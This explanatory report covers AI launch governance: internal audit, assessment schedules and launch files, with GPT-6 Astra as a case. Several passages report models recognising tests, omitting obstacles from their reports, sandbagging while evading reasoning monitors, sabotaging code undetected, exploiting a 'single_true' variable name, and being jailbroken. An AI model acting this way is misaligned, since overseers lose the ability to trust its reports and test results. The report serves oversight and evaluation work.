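The people who understand a risk best are often the ones who profit from taking it. Banks and insurers faced a version of this problem long before AI companies did. Many firms respond by dividing risk management into three "lines of defence". Operating staff take the risk and manage it daily. Risk and compliance specialists set standards, advise the operating staff and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors examine both groups' work and report to the board, so that executives cannot filter the findings.

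In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett applied the model to AI companies. He argued that it could expose risks that nobody was covering, make risk management more effective and help the board oversee management. The first benefit is the most practical for a launch, because the research and security teams may each assume that the other has checked something.

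In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), Schuett argued that an internal audit team could find practices that exist on paper but do not work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and hear from whistleblowers. He also conceded that audits add friction, that senior managers can capture the audit team, and that the team only helps if its members can recognise bad practices. That last condition is hard to meet in AI, where few people can judge a safety case and many of those who can already work for the developers.

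The table shows where the roles at the three companies fit in this model. These placements are inferred from the duties the companies describe, and some roles could belong in more than one row.

| Line | What it does | Closest roles |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Builds and releases the model, and manages the risk directly | Research and product teams, safeguards engineers, program managers for a launch |
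| Oversight | Sets requirements, advises and challenges | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, program managers for the policy |
| Audit | Checks the other two and reports to the board | Internal auditors; in part, the outside firm that checks Anthropic's procedures each year |

The three program managers therefore work in either operations or oversight, and none is an auditor. Google DeepMind's launch program manager belongs to operations, as a member of the go-to-market team. Anthropic's policy program manager belongs to oversight, and OpenAI's governance program manager supports oversight but makes no decisions.

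### Can one person help a launch and check it?

In small teams, one person does more than one of these jobs. The policy manager in Anthropic's July job advertisement both assembles the approval packet and checks that the model meets the standard, so they check a process they also run.

Suppose a classifier's test result is missing on the evening before a release. The program manager could propose using the result from an earlier checkpoint, which would keep the launch on schedule. If the program manager also judges whether the older result is good enough, they are assessing their own solution. They may also have written the schedule that let the test run late, in which case reporting the problem means reporting their own mistake. This can affect even an honest program manager's judgment, because people find it easier to accept a workaround they thought of themselves.

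A program manager who helps with a launch and also signs off on it does not meet an auditor's standard of independence. Auditors do not examine work they were recently responsible for, and the people they examine do not set their pay or goals. The program manager fails the first condition, and probably the second if they have the same boss as the launch team. A board should not count their sign-off as an independent check.

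The check is still useful because much of what a program manager verifies is a matter of record, such as whether the report exists, which checkpoint the evaluators tested, and whether the right person signed. A colleague can confirm any of these in a few minutes, so a false entry is risky and an honest mistake is easy to find. Independence matters far more where the answer depends on judgment, such as whether a gap is minor or an exception is justified. A company could let the same program manager keep the record and coordinate the launch, as long as somebody outside the launch makes those judgments and a third person occasionally checks the record against the evidence.

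The same difficulty exists at more senior levels. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for both carrying out the policy and overseeing compliance with it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group oversees the framework's design and applies it to models, and the chief executive chooses the group's members. Under the governance model, both roles count as oversight because they are close enough to the work to understand it but too involved to audit it.

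The companies' documents partly answer this objection. The Safety Advisory Group can ask for an independent expert opinion on the evidence, but the group itself decides whether to do so, even though its own judgment may be what needs challenging. Anthropic comes closer to an audit by having a third party review its compliance with the main procedural commitments every year. This review can establish whether the right people were involved in an approval and whether it happened on time, but not whether they judged the risk correctly. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* also includes a review of its misalignment assessment, written by Claude, the company's AI model. Claude may catch errors that people missed, but it is not independent of its developer.

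GovAI reports that Anthropic considers wider outside review infeasible at present because no well-established organisations exist to do it. GovAI responds that Anthropic could help create them by committing to work with such reviewers, which would show them that there is demand. A shortage of qualified reviewers explains why a company might begin with internal checks, but it does not make those checks more independent.

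Anthropic's case for version 3.0 contains a better argument based on incentives. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare it. Making the consequences less severe makes it easier for staff to report a dangerous capability honestly, whoever employs them. But an honest report then requires less action, so more depends on whoever reads it and decides what to do.

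## How are capability assessments fitted into a launch schedule?

The people who approve a release depend on test results, and the tests take weeks. To plan a launch, a program manager needs to know which events require the company to run an assessment and how long each part will take. The frameworks describe those events in some detail, but the companies publish much less about how long the assessments take.

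### What triggers an assessment

Growth in training compute (the computing power used to train a model), the passage of time, a new deployment, or a jump in measured ability can trigger an assessment. The first frameworks relied mainly on compute and the calendar. Their measure of compute was "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. OpenAI's 2023 beta framework required tests at every doubling. Anthropic's first policy required them at every fourfold increase, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

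These numbers lead to very different workloads. A company that trains a model with 100 times the effective compute of the last one it tested passes six doublings, but only three fourfold steps or two sixfold steps. Fewer rounds take less work, but the model can change more between them. Anthropic therefore designed its tests to trigger somewhat below the capability level it was worried about, so that a model would not cross that level unnoticed between rounds.

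A compute rule is easy to schedule because engineers know roughly when a training run will reach the next doubling. It works less well when models improve by means other than more compute. By April 2025, developers were increasingly updating models without fully retraining them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, and OpenAI wanted automated tests that could keep pace with these updates. The current rules rely more on releases and measured ability than on compute.

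| Company | Early numerical rule | Main triggers now |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Every doubling of effective compute (2023) | A planned release, or a significant change to an existing model |
| Anthropic | Every fourfold increase, and every three months (2023) | A Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when a model marks a large step up |
| Google DeepMind | Every sixfold increase, and every three months of fine-tuning progress (2024) | The first external release of a new model, or a material gain in a later version |

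Under Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. After each later round of post-training (the stage that refines a model after pre-training), it checks whether the new version has changed enough to need another full assessment. To decide, staff look at the model's size, origins and scores on general benchmarks, and may run quick versions of the dangerous-capability tests.

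Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance were enough to trigger a new assessment. Since April 2026, such a gain has triggered one only if Google also believes it could materially undermine the company's reasons for calling the risk acceptable. This saves time on small updates, but staff now have to predict roughly what an assessment would find to decide whether to run it.

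Google also sets an "alert threshold" for each of its critical levels, meant to give warning before a model can reach that level between assessments. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an outside record of Google's document, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. After an alert, Google has to work out how close the model is to the critical level and prepare a response, which adds work to the schedule even if the model stays below that level. If Google judges the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant, it may instead update the alert threshold. This is reasonable if the old threshold was too sensitive, but raising it after every alert would gradually remove the early warning.

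The test results also determine how much documentation is needed. In April Google added lower, "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. A model at one of these levels needs an assessment of the remaining risk, and a model at a critical level also needs a safety case. The program manager has to reserve time for both documents before knowing whether either will be needed.

Models already on the market create deadlines too. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, under EU rules OpenAI considers at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It must also revise them if post-training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. These reviews can fall in the same week as a launch and need the same experts.

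OpenAI has started to attach requirements to training as well. The monitoring it expanded in August applies to reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The threshold is therefore based on an existing model's capability rather than an amount of compute. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI's September proposal on training runs, calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", so a program manager could not yet schedule them as a fixed requirement with a known duration.

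### OpenAI's reviews between stages

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI described a stage-by-stage process in which the safety reviews before internal and external deployment each cover both the model and its safeguards. The launch date therefore depends on a review that may take place long before work on the announcement starts.

During research, OpenAI does not yet trust the model's alignment, so it relies mostly on containment and monitoring. Frontier models train inside sandboxes and virtual machines on clusters that are cut off from the internet. OpenAI continuously has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It can also halt output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

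Once a model enters internal deployment, employees can give it access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. Containment then offers less protection, so OpenAI depends more on the model's behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system. To approve internal deployment, reviewers therefore need evidence of what the model does with real access, as well as evidence that the sandbox holds.

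Internal use can reveal problems before launch. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that a limited number of staff had used. The model failed in new ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. This is a good argument for a period of internal use before launch, but it also means that the checks before internal use had missed something.

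The length of the internal stage matters because rare failures take time to appear. For example, if a model does something seriously wrong in one of every 1,000 long tasks, staff who give it 500 tasks have about a 39% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) of seeing at least one failure. They need roughly 3,000 tasks to raise that chance to 95%. A team that halves the internal stage to save a week may therefore miss a failure that customers later encounter.

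OpenAI wrote that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, but did not specify which ones must go to the group or how long a review takes. Google and Anthropic have narrower rules for internal use. Google requires approval before "high-risk" internal deployments of models that have reached one of its levels for misalignment or AI research, but its rules on misuse apply only to external releases. Anthropic must analyse a risky internal model within 30 days of finding that it has one, so employees may already be using the model while colleagues write the analysis.

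### What takes time

Evaluators first need a fixed checkpoint and a secure place to test it. In August 2026, a lack of secure environments became a bottleneck at OpenAI. Many of the Astra workloads it had paused were still waiting for upgraded environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to them first. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, gave no end date and said staff would have to wait as long as it took to meet the requirements.

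Evaluators then have to draw out the model's full ability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, lists this as a feature of many companies' policies. Google tries to draw out full ability by giving the model extra computing power to work through each problem and "scaffolding", which is software that helps it plan and use tools. Each improvement can raise the score, and nobody knows in advance how high it can go. If the team cuts this work short, the result still looks complete, but the score is too low, which makes the model seem safer than it is.

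Capability assessments are harder to fit into a launch schedule when models recognise tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the AI commentator Zvi, reports more signs of such awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. A model may behave better when it suspects a test, so evaluators may need to build more realistic tasks before they can rely on good results.

Expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get around the model's protections or make it cause harm, needs people who are often busy elsewhere. Outside evaluators also need contracts, secure access and enough information to run the model properly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to give its external testing partners guidance and security measures for Astra's riskier functions. Preparing these before the checkpoint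 arrives saves time.

Google's framework does not firmly commit to outside testing. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's team, notes that the company does not specify when outside experts take part, what role they play or what information they receive. Without a fixed requirement, a program manager has little basis for objecting when somebody proposes cutting the outside tests to save time.

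OpenAI's announcements and press reports give some real durations, though mostly for whole phases and not for single tests:

| Activity | Duration |
|---|---|
| Astra: from the first public warning to the confirmed Critical finding | 25 days |
| Astra: from the first public warning to the start of release | 27 days |
| OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment | 2 weeks |
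| OpenAI's halt to training and evaluating its most capable models after a containment failure on 20 September | 11 days |
| US government access before release | Up to 30 days |
| Apollo Research's assessment inside OpenAI | 4 months |

The 25 days for Astra show how long a company can take to get from "we cannot rule it out" to a finding, even when it has strong reasons to hurry. The figure is not a clean measure of testing time, because OpenAI had begun testing before the warning and was rebuilding its security at the same time.

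In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi describes Apollo's team of six, which is part of a pilot scheme for embedded evaluators. The scheme covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Four months of work at this depth won't fit into the final weeks before a launch, so it has to begin while a model is still in training or internal use.

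Automation shortens some of the work. After press reports that OpenAI had significantly cut its review times since GPT-4, the company's head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, defended the balance it had struck with automated tests. Automation helps most with repeated runs of the same test, and less when experts disagree about what a result means or when a new kind of failure requires a new test.

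### Government access before release

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the federal government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary. The White House had finalised the testing framework by the beginning of August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or confirm that a company took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive".

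"Up to 30 days" is hard for a program manager to plan around because it sets a maximum but no minimum. Outsiders also cannot see what the government tests or what standard it applies. A company that wants to offer the full period has to hand over a model a month before launch, when its own assessment may have barely started. If training continues after that, the government will have tested a different version from the one customers get.

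The government has also restricted models directly. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had lifted its restrictions on the company's Fable 5 model, and users around the world regained access the next day, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. *AISN #76* also covered a government decision to restrict access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. *AISN #77* reported that OpenAI opened that model to the public on 9 July, after a narrower release. A company can't schedule a decision like this, but it can have everything else ready, as Anthropic apparently did when it restored Fable 5 within a day.

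### A worked example

In this invented schedule, the training team freezes a checkpoint on day 0. Internal tests take 14 days and outside tests take 21, and both start immediately. Safeguard tests take 14 days but start on day 7, because the testers need early results to know which dangerous abilities the safeguards have to cover. Writing the launch file takes five days, review takes three and the decision takes one.

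Writing starts when the last test ends, so the earliest release is:

max(14, 21, 7 + 14) + 5 + 3 + 1 = 30 days after the checkpoint.

The outside tests and the safeguard tests both finish on day 21, so a delay in either delays the launch. The internal tests finish on day 14 and could run seven days late without delaying the launch. If the outside tests and the safeguard tests each have an 80% chance of finishing on time, and their delays are independent, there is only a 64% chance that both will finish on time.

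The plan also leaves no time to fix problems that the tests find. If the safeguard tests end on day 21 and reveal a serious weakness, and fixing it and testing again takes nine days, the release moves to day 39. Similar problems are not unusual. For example, OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests GPT-6.2 refuses after its tests showed that the model had become easier to jailbreak.

Now suppose training runs late and the checkpoint arrives on day 10, but the company has already announced day 30 as the release date. That leaves 20 days for work that needs 30. Cutting the outside tests, the longest item, from 21 days to five would save no time, because the safeguard tests would still end 21 days after the checkpoint.

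The company could also start the safeguard tests as soon as the checkpoint arrives. Both changes together reduce the total to 23 days, which is still three too many. All days in the table count from the checkpoint's arrival.

| | Original plan | Outside tests cut to 5 days | Safeguard tests also start on day 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal tests end | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Outside tests end | 21 | 5 | 5 |
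| Safeguard tests end | 21 | 21 | 14 |
| Writing ends | 26 | 26 | 19 |
| Review ends | 29 | 29 | 22 |
| Decision, earliest release | 30 | 30 | 23 |

In the last column, the outside tests finish nine days before the other two. The company could give the outside evaluators 14 days instead of five and still be ready on day 23. The deep cut would therefore lose nine days of independent testing without saving any time. This is hard to see without drawing up the whole schedule.

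If the safeguard tests start early, the testers do not have the first week of results to guide them. They may spend days attacking protections for an ability the model lacks and overlook an ability it does have. If the internal tests then find something unexpected, part of the safeguard work has to start again.

Every test would have to finish within 11 days of the checkpoint to leave the full nine days for writing, review and decision before the fixed date. Writers could instead start three days before the last tests end, which works if the results are as expected. Otherwise, they will have drafted a conclusion that the evidence does not support and will have no time to replace it.

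### The choices left

The company can move the date. Full testing would put the release on day 40. The compressed plan would put it on day 33 and still give the outside evaluators their 14 days. The main drawbacks of delay are commercial, since customers wait, partners change their plans, and a competitor may launch first. A less obvious risk is that the model keeps improving in training, so someone may propose releasing a newer checkpoint, and some or all of the tests would then have to start again. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

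Another option is to keep the date but limit the release. Google explicitly allows itself to skip the full assessment for a low-risk external deployment, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the responsible internal body accepts the remaining risk. A small release lowers the chance of misuse because fewer people can use the model and the company knows who they are. It protects less against a model that acts harmfully by itself, because one user running an agent on a real network may be enough for that to happen. OpenAI's internal trial of its long-task model was also limited, but it still produced failures that nobody had tested for.

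A limited release can also become a full one by default, because the remaining tests may look like a formality once selected customers have the model and nothing has gone wrong. A first week without problems among a few hundred users is weak evidence about what millions will try. The program manager can reduce this risk by recording, before the limited release, which results the company needs to widen access and who has to confirm them.

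The company could also rely on tests of an earlier checkpoint. If evaluators finished a full assessment of a version from three weeks before, they would only have to show that nothing important has changed since. They could do this the way Google checks later versions, by comparing general benchmarks first and then running quick versions of the dangerous-capability tests. This could take days instead of weeks.

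Later training may change something the quick comparison does not measure. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but both were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, and GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. Anyone who compared only the overall results would have missed both changes, although these are separate releases and two checkpoints three weeks apart would probably differ less. If the company uses older tests, the launch file should identify the checkpoint behind each result and describe the training that followed.

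The options can be combined. In the example, the company could give the late checkpoint to a few trusted testers on day 30, relying on an earlier assessment and a quick comparison. The outside tests of the late checkpoint would run their full 21 days and end on day 31. After writing, review and a decision, the company could open the model to everyone on day 40, the same day it would have done so if it had moved the whole launch.

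## What do decision-makers read before a launch?

In the worked example, staff had five days to write the launch file and reviewers had three days to read it. No company has published a complete file. OpenAI's framework specifies two of the documents, the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report, and much of the content of both appears in the company's publications on GPT-6 Astra. The rest of this table is reconstructed from the duties in the companies' job advertisements.

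| Document | Who writes it | What the program manager checks | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment results | Evaluators | Which checkpoint and settings produced each score, and which tests are missing | Most scores, without details that would help an attacker |
| Safeguard tests | Safeguards team | Whether a result covers the model alone or the whole system | A summary |
| Security review | Security team | Which controls are running and which are only planned | A general description |
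| Risk table | Program manager, with the owner of each risk | Whether every risk has an owner, a protection and a date | The main risks, without owners or dates |
| Dissenting views | The people who disagree | Whether their own words reach the decision-makers | Usually nothing |
| Draft system card | Research, safety and communications staff | Whether its claims match the internal reports | The final version |
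| Monitoring plan | Safeguards engineers | Who answers an alert, how fast, and who can stop the model | Roughly which products the monitors cover |
| Decision memo | Program manager or committee staff | Whether the summary keeps the limits of the evidence | The decision and some of the reasons |

### Test results, safeguards and security

A program manager reading the assessment results needs to know how the model earned each score. Astra, for example, scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in one task, Astra received the description and patch for a known flaw but failed to build a working attack from it. It then recalled a different known flaw and used that one to take control of the target. The result is impressive, but it depended partly on memory, and a memo that gives only the percentage leaves that out.

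Comparisons with older models need the same care. OpenAI scored ExploitBench slightly differently for Astra than it had in the GPT-5.6 Sol system card, and the change raised scores a little. A program manager who copied Sol's old score into the new file would make the improvement look larger than it was.

For each safeguard, OpenAI chooses how to measure its effectiveness and what level it must reach. Astra's 91.5% refusal rate covers the model alone, without the classifiers that protect customers' use of it. OpenAI also attacked the model and its safeguards together, and one measured part of that automated work used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours.

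Those attacks revealed new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. The difference may be due to access, since much of the internal testing let attackers see the model's reasoning and the secret rules behind the safeguards. A launch file should include both findings, because a reader who saw only the outside result would think the safeguards were stronger than the internal tests suggest.

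The public sees only a summary of the Safeguards Report, because the full version contains information that attackers could use. The Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership relied on the full version when they judged the safeguards sufficient. Outsiders can check that judgment only against the published evidence.

The security review has to cover the company's own systems as well as the product. For Astra, OpenAI encrypted checkpoints, tightened access to them, and required the model to pass alignment tests before employees could use it. The program manager needs a list of workloads and their status to know which ones to pause, because a policy requiring isolation doesn't show that a particular training job is isolated.

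### Risks, disagreements and monitoring

The risk table connects these reports to the people responsible for acting on them. According to its governance framework, OpenAI currently estimates the severity and probability of harm for cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Part of such a table for Astra might look like this. The risks, protections and gaps come from OpenAI's publications, but the owners are guesses.

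| Risk | Protection | Known gap | Likely owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user builds an attack on a hardened system | Refusals, classifiers, limits on access | New jailbreaks keep appearing | Safeguards |
| The model acts beyond what the user authorised | Alignment training, live monitoring | The monitor may react too late | Alignment |
| Somebody steals the weights | Encryption, access controls, network limits | OpenAI publishes few test results | Security |
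| A monitor stops legitimate work | User review of the flagged action | Tasks run through the API simply stop | Product |

The last risk is commercial, but it belongs in the table because it creates pressure to weaken the other protections. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could interrupt even long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. If customers complain after launch, someone will propose a less sensitive monitor. The owner of the second risk should have a say in that decision.

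Dissenting views are the easiest part of the file to lose. A program manager who paraphrases an objection tends to make it milder, so attaching the original is safer. Astra's system card mentions no disagreement inside the Safety Advisory Group. There may have been none, or OpenAI may have kept it internal.

The card includes the reservations of outside evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. But the institute had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, which is how the model could do the most damage. A summary stating only that the institute had "evaluated monitorability" would be accurate but would give decision-makers too much confidence.

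The draft system card repeats many of the file's claims in public, so an error in one document quickly spreads to others. OpenAI changed Astra's card on three days in the month of its release. It corrected health scores that came from a misconfigured test and clarified that a lack of observed alignment failures does not prove the model reliable. The card's opening summary now also says that the model's awareness of being tested limits the alignment results. OpenAI's separate safety overview is nearly identical but lacks that sentence. A program manager can prevent such mismatches by keeping a list of every place where a claim appears.

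The monitoring plan covers what happens once customers have the model. Astra's misalignment monitor runs alongside the model and can pause or end a conversation, but a harmful action can finish before the monitor intervenes, so the plan also needs someone who can investigate and limit the damage.

### How a test result becomes a recommendation

One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge. OpenAI had decided that a score of 80%, or 48 correct answers, would suggest that a model had reached the High level for biology, at which it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat.

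Astra answered 38 questions correctly, or 63.3%, which is well below the threshold. But it had refused many questions or answered them only in part, because OpenAI trains it to avoid such topics. An attacker who got around the refusals might obtain those answers, so OpenAI counted these responses as correct. This added 16 answers and raised the score to 90%.

This is an upper bound, since Astra would probably have got some of the 16 wrong. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra for OpenAI, excludes refused questions from its scores. With that method, Astra would score 38 out of 44, or about 86%. The same answers can therefore score 63%, 86% or 90%, so the memo has to include the scoring method.

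The evaluators then compare this result with the others. Astra scored above the threshold on three of the four tests for the High level, but OpenAI suspects that two of those three have become too easy to be informative. If so, Astra passed the threshold on only one of the two informative tests. As a precaution, OpenAI treated Astra as High, and added that laboratory studies might change this conclusion.

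A model at the High level must have safeguards against misuse before release, so its file must include evidence that they work. The Safety Advisory Group weighs that evidence and considers what other companies' models already make possible before making its recommendation.

### A sample memo

In this invented memo, a company wants to release a model called K. Its evaluators have tested K for the Critical level in cybersecurity.

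| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | Should we release K to all customers on 20 May? |
| Finding | K solved 11 of 20 challenges on hardened software. We had agreed that 12 would suggest the Critical level. We have not ruled out that level. |
| Uncertainty | An expert trial runs until 2 June. Two evaluators expect K to pass 12 with better tools. We tested an earlier checkpoint than the one customers would get. |
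| Options | A: release to everyone on 20 May. B: release to 40 vetted organisations on 20 May, with advanced cyber functions off. C: wait for the trial. |
| Recommendation | B. The head of security prefers C, and her reasons are attached. |
| Conditions | The safeguards team switches on monitoring for every task that uses tools by 19 May. The evaluators repeat the main tests on the final checkpoint by 2 June. Nobody widens access until the advisory group has reviewed the trial. |
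| Signatories | Heads of evaluations, safeguards and security, each for their own evidence; chair of the advisory group for the recommendation; chief executive for the decision |

Suppose an assistant shortens the finding for an executive to "K: no threshold reached". This omits the uncertainty in the result. K did score below 12, but 20 challenges are a small sample. If K could solve 60% of such challenges on average, the rate that 12 out of 20 represents, it would still score 11 or fewer about 40% of the time.

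The shorter sentence presents a gap in the evidence as a fact about the model. If K is below the threshold, there is little reason to limit access or wait for the trial, so the executive chooses A, and the conditions attached to B no longer apply. Every customer then gets K on 20 May, 13 days before the trial ends, and perhaps without the monitoring.

Under OpenAI's framework, if a model's automated test results stay below the levels set for those tests, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model has not reached a threshold and recommend no further action. If a model appears likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI starts work on safeguards before the finding is final.

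Astra's case shows how similar the two messages can sound. On 10 August, Help Net Security correctly reported both that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for Astra and that it had not classified Astra as Critical. The second statement remained accurate for another 22 days, but anyone who passed on only that one would have given colleagues no reason to pause anything.

A program manager can guard against this by having the signatories approve the short version as well as the full memo. The head of evaluations signed "we have not ruled out that level" and would probably have refused to sign the assistant's sentence.

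### The file for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's real file is internal, but its publications allow a partial reconstruction.

| Date in 2026 | Conclusion | Published evidence | Conditions | Not public at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI could not rule out Critical | A mention of recent tests and expert assessments, with no scores | Stricter isolation, monitoring of all agent use, a pause for work that did not comply | The scores and the names of the tests |
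| 1 September | Astra was Critical, and its safeguards were sufficient for release | Cyber scores, short accounts of the expert trials, tests of refusals and alignment | Advanced cyber work for a small group of testers first, monitors that can stop tasks | Outside evaluators' results, the length of the trials, findings on evading monitors |
| 3 September | OpenAI began the release | The system card | A limited set of organisations first, with full cyber safeguards | The full Safeguards Report, the advisory group's recommendation, the names of the products Astra broke into |

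The tests behind OpenAI's 7 August announcement were only a few days old, and the company still called the evidence "preliminary" in its 18 August post on pacing development. During these weeks, outsiders had to rely on the company's account. This is less troubling than if the claim had been reassuring, because OpenAI had little to gain from exaggerating a danger that delayed its own product, except perhaps some publicity for the model's abilities.

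On 1 September OpenAI claimed that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk, which favoured release. It wrote in the same post that it was still carrying out a new round of attacks on those safeguards. It may have had enough interim results to decide, but a careful launch file would have listed the unfinished round as a condition, with someone responsible for reopening the decision if the results were bad. Axios reported that day that OpenAI would not give a date for the broader release, which began two days later.

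The system card also gave more detail on the evidence for the Critical finding. In the browser trial, experts supervised Astra for safety but could not give it ideas. OpenAI let it run up to 64 copies of itself as helpers. Astra broke in after 29 hours, but the experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public one. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. Without that adaptation, the result would have been much weaker evidence about hardened systems.

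Irregular, a security company, found weaker capabilities than OpenAI did. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and some of its attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But none succeeded against a fully hardened target, and Astra failed all seven challenges in the hardest group. Irregular's targets and methods differed from OpenAI's, so the two sets of results do not contradict each other. Still, a committee could have disagreed, based on these results, about whether Astra could break into "many" hardened systems, as one version of the Critical definition requires. Given how much harm a mistake could do, OpenAI's choice of the stricter label is easy to defend.

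The most important addition, disclosed on 3 September, was that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Two days earlier, OpenAI had presented monitoring of Astra's reasoning as one of its protections. In one test, OpenAI told both models to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects and to hide it. A monitor that read only their written reasoning caught Sol nearly every time but Astra in fewer than 11% of cases.

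This matters for the whole file because a model that can deliberately do badly without detection could make itself look safer. OpenAI acknowledged that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra doing this. But Astra was following instructions in this test, and monitors that also saw its actions did much better in several other tests, though not on the questions about dangerous subjects. OpenAI's alignment tests also found fewer violations of safety limits than with Sol. The finding is therefore a reason to distrust low scores somewhat, but not evidence that Astra faked any.

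This release depended heavily on its conditions on access. OpenAI gives approved defenders a less restricted version of Astra through its Daybreak Blue programme. In a test that asked for working demonstrations of attacks, standard Astra completed 2.4% of requests, while Astra with Daybreak Blue completed 92%. Anyone approving the launch was therefore approving two quite different products, and needed to know how OpenAI would check who got the less restricted one.

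### Findings that rest on judgment

Numbers in a launch file can look more objective than they are. For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI asks whether a model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat. The company cannot test this directly, so it uses harmless prediction tasks that require related skills. Staff then have to decide what score would be worrying.

| Prediction task | Astra's best result | OpenAI's line |
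|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a viral shell package | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations change a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which coronaviruses enter which animals' cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How a virus and bacterial DNA evolve together (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

For the last three tasks, the line came partly from a survey of 14 outside experts, and OpenAI concedes that setting it was "difficult". Outside experts have less at stake in a release than employees would, but 14 is a small sample, and their answers are opinions. The results for those three tasks are far enough from the lines that moving the lines modestly would not matter. The result for the first task is closer, and Astra would have crossed that line if OpenAI had set it at 0.50 instead of 0.60.

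Expert surveys can help set a test's threshold, but they don't fix flaws in the test itself. OpenAI used a survey of 20 experts to help set the thresholds for two older tests. In one of them, the model had to find which of five candidate proteins binds to a target, without being told that only one was correct. Some checkpoints worked this out from a variable whose name contained "single_true". OpenAI has now retired both tests.

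The finding that Astra is below the High level for automating AI research involves even more judgment. OpenAI defines that level as the equivalent of giving each of its researchers a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. No single test measures this. In the test that comes closest, Astra fixed 78% of 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days. OpenAI writes that this is below its threshold for the High level but gives no number for the threshold when discussing the result, so readers cannot tell how close Astra came.

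The complaint that OpenAI decides for itself what counts as "sufficient" protection therefore applies to capabilities too. Judgment is unavoidable, since waiting for a perfect test would mean either never releasing a model or ignoring the risk. But a launch file can make that judgment visible to decision-makers by stating the line, who chose it and when, and what result would have changed their minds.

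### Reports between launches

Leaders also need information when no launch is near. A regular status report usually covers the state of each safety requirement, the open risks, and the decisions leaders have to make. The companies do not publish these reports.

Totals can hide the most important item. A report might mark a launch green because 19 of 20 requirements are complete, even though the missing one is the monitor that every other protection depends on. A better report begins with that item, what happens if it is late, and who has to decide. It also lists the assessments that have changed since the last report, because a risk that has moved from "low" to "unclear" may need attention sooner than one that has been "medium" for months.

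Some news is too urgent to wait for the next report. OpenAI's internal monitoring gives each alert a priority, and the highest-priority alerts page the security team. In tests, GPT-6 Sol sometimes managed to sabotage code without triggering a highest-priority alert. Automatic escalation therefore needs a backup, such as a person who regularly reads a sample of the lower-priority alerts.

The program manager needs rules for escalating ordinary problems too. For example, they might tell the head of safeguards when a safeguard is more than three days late, and take a problem that threatens a condition of release straight to the executive who approved it. Fixed rules make it easier to report bad news because the program manager does not have to decide each time whether a problem is worth a senior person's attention.

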